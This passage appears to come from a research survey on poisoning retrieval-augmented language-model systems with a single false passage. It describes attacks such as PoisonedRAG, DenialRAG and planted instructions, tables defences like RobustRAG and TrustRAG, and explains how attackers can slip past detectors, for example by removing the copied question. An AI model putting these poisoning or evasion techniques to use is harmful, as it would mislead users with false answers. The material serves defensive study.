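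In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with short true or false statements, and looked only at questions that each model could answer correctly without context. A false statement alone made the models switch to its answer 75.4% of the time. Adding a true statement reduced the rate to 21.0%.

The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false statement came first and 3.9% of the time when the true statement came first. Both statements were bare claims, like those in PoisonedRAG passages, and the position of those passages also mattered in some tests.

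The frontier models in Zhurekbay and colleagues' test may therefore have resisted the planted passages because they made better use of the genuine ones, rather than because they already knew more of the answers. The researchers did not check whether the models could answer the questions without any passages. Giving GPT-5.5 the same planted passages with no genuine ones would help distinguish between these explanations.

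The false answer's plausibility also matters. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that models relied more on memory when a contradicting passage was less plausible. Jeripity Venkata reports that in their results, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was supposed to answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible passage contradicted its memory. An attacker can exploit this by choosing 24 episodes rather than 240 as the target answer.

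The findings are less consistent for facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that changeable facts were harder to override with new text, and that changeability predicted this better than popularity did. But PURPOSE's update claims worked best on changeable facts, at least on MS-MARCO. In Jeripity Venkata's data, popularity predicted resistance but the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not, though nearly all the facts were stable. An attack that invents an event may also work differently from a passage that only gives another answer.

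### Reasoning and checking

Reasoning could help a model defend what it knows. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning let models recall facts they could hardly reach otherwise, even for simple questions that need no working out. However, when a model invented a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. A planted passage could also introduce a false fact during reasoning, though they did not test this. In the AdversarialCoT experiments, a reasoning model resisted hijacking instructions much better than an ordinary one, but resisted PoisonedRAG's false claims only slightly better.

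A model that can recognise a false document when asked to check it may still accept that document while doing another task. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. They built false documents and kept only those that all five models they tested, using web search, labelled false when asked to verify them. Three of those models then ran the agents. One false document raised the share of reports endorsing the false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%.

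The document's rank in the search results hardly mattered, and adding more false documents did not consistently make the false conclusion more likely to reach the report. The conclusion was more likely to reach the report if the document arrived just before the agent began writing than if it arrived earlier, perhaps because the agent had less time to find evidence against it.

Wang, Chu and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same failure with true statements about the wrong year, place or person. Even when a model correctly judged in a separate test that a statement did not apply to the question, it chose the answer the statement suggested 20.3% of the time.

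### Models newer than GPT-5.5

No one seems to have published a test of a one-passage attack on a leading model released after GPT-5.5. The attacks published in September and October 2026 weren't tested on one either, since *ToxicRAG* used only small models and MONOLOGUE used the four open models in the table above. *MisleadQA* used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only to help build and check the questions.

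The closest evidence on newer models comes from *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used misleading worked examples instead of retrieved passages. Each prompt presented a false scientific or historical rule, gave several examples that followed it, and then asked a question with a known correct answer. Among replies that matched either the correct answer or the false rule's answer, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

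These scores show that newer models can still follow false context, but they don't predict how well a single passage would mislead a model. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, removing the examples raised the score by an average of 30 points, while removing the statement of the rule raised it by 8. Most of the effect came from repeated examples, which a passage about the number of episodes in a television season would not normally contain.

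## Defences when only one retrieved passage is false

Even if a model would base its answer on a false passage, the system around it can limit the passage's effect. Genuine passages may outnumber the false one, which may also contradict what the model learned in training, look unusual beside the other results, or come from a source the operator never approved.

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran five one-passage attacks against four defences that act after retrieval. The table shows the attacks' success rates, scored by string matching and averaged over six models and the three question sets.

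| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 53% | 30% | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| AuthChain | 67% | 40% | 44% | 40% | 19% |
| Planted instruction | 74% | 30% | 64% | 26% | 19% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 74% | 42% | 61% | 39% | 20% |
| DenialRAG | 76% | 47% | 44% | 47% | 18% |

Every defence helped on average, but only RobustRAG brought all five attacks down to about the same level.

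### Separate answers and a vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer the question separately from each group. A group can be as small as one passage. In the keyword version, the system then counts how many answers contain each keyword, so repeating a keyword within one answer does not raise its count. The system discards the rare keywords, and the model writes the final reply from the remaining ones without seeing the passages.

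Suppose four of the top five passages for the Chicago Fire question give 23 and the fifth, a DenialRAG passage, gives 24. When the model answers from each passage separately, 23 is counted four times and 24 once, so any threshold from two to four keeps 23 and removes 24. The denial has little effect because the model reads it in a prompt with no other passages to discredit. It could even add a fifth count for 23, if the model's answer from that passage mentions that 23 is a misconception.

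Now suppose only one genuine passage gives the number, and the other three are about the cast or other seasons. The model should answer "I don't know" for those three, leaving one count each for 23 and 24. A threshold of one keeps both numbers, so the model has to choose between them. A threshold of two removes both, so the model has to answer from memory or decline. Such ties may be common, since for most questions in one Natural Questions benchmark, only one retrieved passage contained the correct answer.

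RobustRAG's other version combines the groups' probabilities for each next token instead of counting keywords. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so if the system averages over m groups, one false group can change the average by at most 1/m. For example, if the model assigns "23" a probability of 0.9 with each of four genuine passages and 0 with the false one, the average is 0.72.

### What the guarantee covers

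For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that RobustRAG's answer stays correct whatever the false passage contains and wherever it ranks. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model, the collection and the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of questions with such a proof.

On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no certified accuracy. For about a third of the questions, RobustRAG was right without an attack but was not proven to stay right under one, though an attack on those questions might still fail.

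The guarantee covers a fixed number of false passages, typically one among ten in these tests, rather than a fixed number of documents. A single long planted document could exceed that number if the system splits it into several retrievable passages. The guarantee also requires the useful genuine passages to outnumber the false ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that otherwise even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone. Computing the guarantee requires knowing the correct answer, so it describes performance on a test set and users cannot use it to check whether a particular reply is safe.

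### What remains after the vote

RobustRAG gives each passage one vote, so persuasive writing makes almost no difference. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, RobustRAG cut DenialRAG's success rate from 89% to 17%. The other four attacks, which succeeded between 50% and 87% of the time without a defence, fell to between 16% and 20%.

The remaining success rates were higher on HotpotQA, at 34% to 39% for Mistral-7B and 38% to 44% for Llama 3.1 8B. The only results above 40% in the whole test were on Llama 3.1 8B, at 44% for the planted instruction and 42% for DenialRAG. HotpotQA answers often depend on facts from two passages, which a model cannot combine if it sees only one passage at a time. The planted passage gives a complete answer by itself, so it may receive a vote while the genuine passages receive none.

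Sampling passages in overlapping groups might help defend against a single false passage. The defence in *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples groups of three from eight retrieved passages and combines the groups' internal representations. In its standard test, one of the eight passages is false and appears in 21 of the 56 possible groups (37.5%). Grouping can let the genuine passages support each other, but it also gives the false passage more influence.

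Some of the replies that still contain the target answer after RobustRAG's vote would contain it without an attack. With clean collections, Dahal and Xiong found the target answer in 17% to 19% of two small models' replies on HotpotQA and 2% to 5% on Natural Questions. If Mistral-7B had the same rates, they would account for about half of DenialRAG's remaining 37% success rate on HotpotQA, but less than a third of its 17% on Natural Questions.

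That comparison is rough, because Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly, which probably lowers the background rate. A defence can also change the background rate. In Dahal and Xiong's test, an adapted version of RobustRAG reduced the number of clean HotpotQA replies containing the target answer from 17 to 7 out of 100. Against a background rate of 7%, most of the remaining HotpotQA successes would be due to the attack. Running the defended system on a clean collection with the same questions would settle this.

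### Checking passages against the model's memory

AstuteRAG uses the model's own knowledge as an additional source. *Astute RAG* (2024) presents it as a remedy for poor retrieval in general, not only for attacks. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes three stages:

1. Before it sees any documents, the model writes passages from memory.
2. The model compares these with the retrieved passages, each labelled with its source, then groups those that agree and drops those that seem unreliable. It can repeat this step.
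3. The model writes one answer for each group and chooses between them, considering the source, how many passages agree, how thorough they are and its own confidence.

This stage could break the tie in the Chicago Fire example. If the model correctly answers without retrieval that season 4 had 23 episodes, two sources support 23 and one supports 24. If it gives no answer, or the wrong number, the stage does not help.

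The results varied greatly between models. The table gives DenialRAG's success rates on Natural Questions in Zhurekbay and colleagues' test.

| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 86% | 53% | 77% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% | 50% | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 46% | 48% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 18% | 41% | 68% | 12% |
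| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 19% | 36% | 8% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 28% | 26% | 62% | 8% |

AstuteRAG reduced DenialRAG's success from 69% to 8% on GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 77% on Mistral-7B. On GPT-5.2, none of the five attacks succeeded more than 12% of the time on any question set. AstuteRAG does not always protect newer models better. It protected GPT-4o-mini much better than GPT-5-mini and did nothing for DeepSeek-V4-flash. The weaker results may have occurred because a model could not produce the correct answer from memory, or because it could but still used the document's answer. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

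*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar check with a filter that sorts the passages into two clusters by their vectors and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike. This works against several forgeries written in the same way, but a lone forgery has no near-duplicate. The filter keeps it by design, because removing its cluster could also remove genuine passages. A second stage has to handle the forgery. The model generates text from what it learned in training, merges this with the retrieved passages while discarding conflicting material, and assesses whether that text or the documents are more reliable.

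Zhou and colleagues tested the defences on Mistral-Nemo-12B with one PoisonedRAG passage. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the system's accuracy without an attack.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68%, 78% | 51%, 69% | 43%, 82% |
| RobustRAG | 27%, 54% | 9%, 57% | 9%, 72% |
| InstructRAG | 59%, 73% | 40%, 65% | 36%, 83% |
| AstuteRAG | 24%, 76% | 10%, 72% | 16%, 84% |
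| TrustRAG, filter only | 54%, 74% | 40%, 66% | 44%, 79% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 13%, 78% | 11%, 69% | 12%, 82% |

As intended, the second stage provided most of the protection. TrustRAG was much less effective in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, where it lowered PoisonedRAG's average success rate only from 53% to 50%. Their results for that attack look more like those of the filter alone, so their version of TrustRAG may have had a different second stage.

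They suggest that TrustRAG struggles with passages that explain why sources disagree. Their average results support this for CorruptRAG, which still succeeded 61% of the time against TrustRAG, but not for DenialRAG. DenialRAG's passages explain the disagreement in the most detail, yet TrustRAG reduced their success rate by 32 percentage points. It reduced PoisonedRAG's by only 3 points, although PoisonedRAG's passages make their claims without explaining the disagreement.

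Testing on public trivia also makes these defences look better than they might be elsewhere. Mistral-Nemo-12B answered 70% of the Natural Questions set correctly without retrieval and 69% with clean retrieval. A defence that discarded every document would therefore have lost no accuracy on that set, and a planted passage could not have affected it. The model could not fall back on memory for a figure that appears only in a company wiki. The HotpotQA result is stronger evidence for TrustRAG. The model's accuracy was 57% from memory alone and 74% with TrustRAG under the PoisonedRAG attack, so the defence was still using the documents.

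### Telling the model to be sceptical

InstructRAG has the model reason explicitly about which passages to trust before it answers. It barely helped the two smallest models against DenialRAG, but it cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 18% for GPT-5-mini and from 69% to 19% for GPT-5.2. In Zhou and colleagues' HotpotQA test on Mistral-Nemo-12B, however, it raised the planted instruction's success rate from 49% to 64%.

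Dahal and Xiong reported a similar failure with a simpler defence, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with one PoisonedRAG passage. With the instruction, the rate at which the model was judged to endorse the target answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

The reason is unclear. A warning that some evidence may be unreliable does not help the model work out which passage is false. The instruction may also have led the model to commit to one answer more often, which can help the attacker when a false passage is present. With a clean collection, the instruction reduced the number of HotpotQA replies containing the target answer from 17 to 4, as one would expect if the model discussed fewer alternatives.

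Zhang and colleagues tested a prompt that told GPT-4 Turbo to ignore any instructions that followed. On Natural Questions, this lowered the planted instruction's success rate from 78% to 63%. CorruptRAG's fixed wording stayed at 94%, and its rewritten version fell from 93% to 92%. The CorruptRAG passages contain claims about the evidence, not direct commands, so the model could follow the prompt and still use those claims in its answer.

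### Looking for the passage that stands out

A planted passage that contains a copy of the question can get a much higher retrieval score than the genuine passages retrieved with it. Dahal and Xiong's score-gap detector measures this difference, and the system declines to answer when the gap exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on clean questions so that the detector would flag about 1% of them.

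The detector works best when the attacker plants only one passage, which is also the hardest setting for the attacker. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage but none of 96 with five, because all five retrieved passages were then forgeries with similarly high scores, so none stood out.

On Natural Questions, however, the score-gap detector caught only 32 of 64 successful one-passage attacks. A related detector, which measures how spread out the scores are, caught 36. HotpotQA's long, name-filled questions probably make a copy stand out more than the shorter Natural Questions do. On HotpotQA, the score-gap detector still caught 61 of 63 successful attacks when the researchers changed the scoring method, processing all passages to the same length and using cosine similarity.

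The tests of this detector used PoisonedRAG passages, which copy the question. An attacker who instead works the question's entities into the text, as AuthChain does, might produce a smaller score gap. Results for Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge attack hint at this, as the score-gap detector caught 10 of the attack's 27 successes with Contriever and none of 18 with another retriever.

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) repeatedly masks random parts of the passage or the encoder and measures how the similarity score responds to small changes in the retriever's parameters. It then lowers the rank of passages whose response varies a lot between runs. The method is meant for text that an attacker has optimised against the retriever, and the researchers do not assume that every false passage is unstable. It may be less effective against a fluent passage that repeats the question.

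A language model can also read each passage and decide whether to remove it. Zhang and colleagues' detector caught most planted instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages on Natural Questions, and none on HotpotQA or MS-MARCO. It was prompted to check only for explicit instructions, so it missed passages that mislead without them. A detector could instead look for passages that dismiss other sources, but genuine corrections also do this.

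The reported 20% false-alarm rate for this detector is doubtful. In the planted-instruction test, the same detector wrongly flagged only 1% of clean passages, although both tests should have used the same prompt and mostly the same clean passages. The 20% figure may come from a calculation error, since it matches the share of passages that are false (one in five).

### Detectors that rank well but decide badly

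A filter has to score forged passages as more suspicious than genuine ones, and it needs a threshold that separates the two. Researchers often report only AUROC, which measures the ranking. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen forgery gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine passage. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, show how a filter can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly every forgery. Their detector had learned, among other things, to treat short medical passages as suspicious. After they padded the forgeries to a normal length with shuffled words, most forgeries still scored as more suspicious than most genuine passages, so the AUROC was still 0.953. But 98.6% of the forgeries fell below the detector's chosen threshold and were missed. With a new threshold that flagged 5% of genuine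 passages, it would have missed 32.1%.

Other filters depended on the question copied into the poisoned passage. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt a published filter called RAGuard, which checks how predictable the two halves of a passage are and how closely the passage matches the question. It missed 19.1% of the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions. When they deleted the copied question and changed nothing else, it missed 76.3%, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The lower AUROC means that the filter's scores separated poisoned from clean passages less well, so the threshold was not the only problem here.

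A much simpler test flags any passage that contains the user's question word for word. It caught every original forgery and flagged 2.5% of genuine passages, but it missed 88.2% of the forgeries once the copied question was removed. A GPT-2 perplexity filter missed every forgery, with or without the copied question, so fluent false text can be predictable.

These results come mainly from attacks with five passages per question, but the copied question is just as common in one-passage attacks. Leaving it out can make a passage less likely to be retrieved. In Kumar and Sahaym's collection of about 24,000 documents, the system still retrieved 93% of passages without the question, but in PoisonedRAG's own test on the full Natural Questions collection, only 48% reached the top five. A check for copied questions may therefore be worth having even though an attacker can evade it.

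Kumar and Sahaym also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight used forgeries that contained the target question, and five used forgeries with another giveaway, such as an unusual length or repeated text. Twelve did not report how often the defence flagged genuine material at the threshold it used. Without that figure, a high detection rate could mean that the filter removes almost everything.

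### Prevented and introduced errors

A defence can stop the target answer in some replies and cause it in others. Dahal and Xiong compare each reply with and without the defence, using the same question and the same retrieved passages:

net reduction = prevented errors − introduced errors

The table shows the researchers' results for Llama 3 8B with one PoisonedRAG passage and 100 questions per set. A defence prevents an error if the attacker's target answer appears only without the defence, and introduces one if that answer appears only with it. The researchers adapted RobustRAG and TrustRAG to a common test system, so the tested versions are not exact reproductions of the originals.

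| Defence | HotpotQA, prevented and introduced | HotpotQA, string matches | HotpotQA, judged endorsements | Natural Questions, string matches | Natural Questions, judged endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG, adapted | 15 and 15 | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 7 and 19 | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG, adapted | 20 and 20 | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

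TrustRAG had no net effect on HotpotQA when errors were counted by string matching, but it was the best of the three defences when replies were judged on whether they endorsed the target answer. String matching counted 20 errors prevented and 20 introduced. The researchers read all 40 replies and confirmed 16 of the prevented errors but only 6 of the introduced ones, because the other 14 replies mentioned the target answer without endorsing it. The net reduction among these replies was therefore about 10 errors, not 0.

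RobustRAG made almost no difference on HotpotQA by either measure, but it roughly halved endorsements on Natural Questions. This is consistent with the weakness of answering from each passage separately when a question requires several passages. An early version of the test saved only the first line of RobustRAG's final reply, so string matching found 23 successes on HotpotQA instead of 60.

Subtracting the results for a clean collection can also mislead. With TrustRAG on, the number of clean HotpotQA replies containing the target answer rose from 17 to 29, while the number under attack stayed at 60. The difference shrank from 43 to 31, which looks like a 12-point improvement but is due only to clean replies mentioning the target answer more often.

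### Refusals, lost accuracy and genuine updates

In Zhou and colleagues' test on clean collections, RobustRAG's accuracy was 24 points below the undefended system's on HotpotQA, 12 points below on Natural Questions and 10 points below on MS-MARCO. Xiang and colleagues found no such loss on RealtimeQA, so the loss depends heavily on whether one passage is enough to answer the question. Generating separate answers also takes more computing, since with five groups the model has to run five times before it can write the final reply.

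Zhou and colleagues report that TrustRAG loses no clean accuracy, but Dahal and Xiong could not confirm this for their version. That version's replies were long, with a median of about 170 words, and the judge could not decide whether they were correct for 147 of 200 clean questions from HotpotQA and 139 of 200 from Natural Questions. A low endorsement rate is weaker evidence of a useful defence if the replies are also too vague to answer the question.

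Refusing to answer stops the false claim but lets an attacker block answers to a chosen question. The score-gap detector has this weakness because it refuses whenever it flags a suspected forgery, even if four genuine passages give the correct answer. Removing the suspicious passage and answering from the rest would avoid this, provided the filter picks the right one.

A vote can also reject a genuine correction. Suppose the network corrected an error by publishing a page giving 24 episodes, while four older pages still gave 23. RobustRAG would count four answers against one and return 23, just as it would if the new page were forged. Checking passages against the model's memory has the same problem when the fact changed after training. Kumar and Sahaym did not test whether the filters can tell a poisoned update from a legitimate one, so their false-alarm rates leave out the genuine passages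 that most resemble an attack.

### Controlling what enters the collection

An operator can check where a passage came from instead of judging its content. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested this on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The operator keeps a list of approved documents, and a filter withholds text from any document not on it. The tests compared this filter with a check that each sentence in an answer follows from the source it cites.

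Without a defence, planted text succeeded on 33 of 150 questions, with five passages per question. Both defences met the target He had set for reducing attacks, but their side effects were very different. In its main configuration, the source filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, though a variant that used the system's other data differently lost 32 points. Every configuration with the citation check refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack and lost up to 74 points of clean accuracy. In the main tests, the check only ever found that it could not confirm an answer, never that a source contradicted one.

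However, the source filter did not cover the system's graph of facts and descriptions extracted from the documents, which did not record which document each description came from. When He left a genuine amendment off the approved list, its wording still reached the model through the graph for 14 of 16 questions. This kept the answers accurate, but planted text could reach the model the same way. He therefore recommends checking documents before the system indexes them, through a process that identifies who submitted each document and keeps a log.

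This process suits a fixed set of official documents better than the open web or a wiki that every employee can edit. It does not help if someone with permission to edit an approved document inserts the false claim into it. The operator also has to add each genuine amendment promptly, because otherwise the process excludes it along with forged updates.
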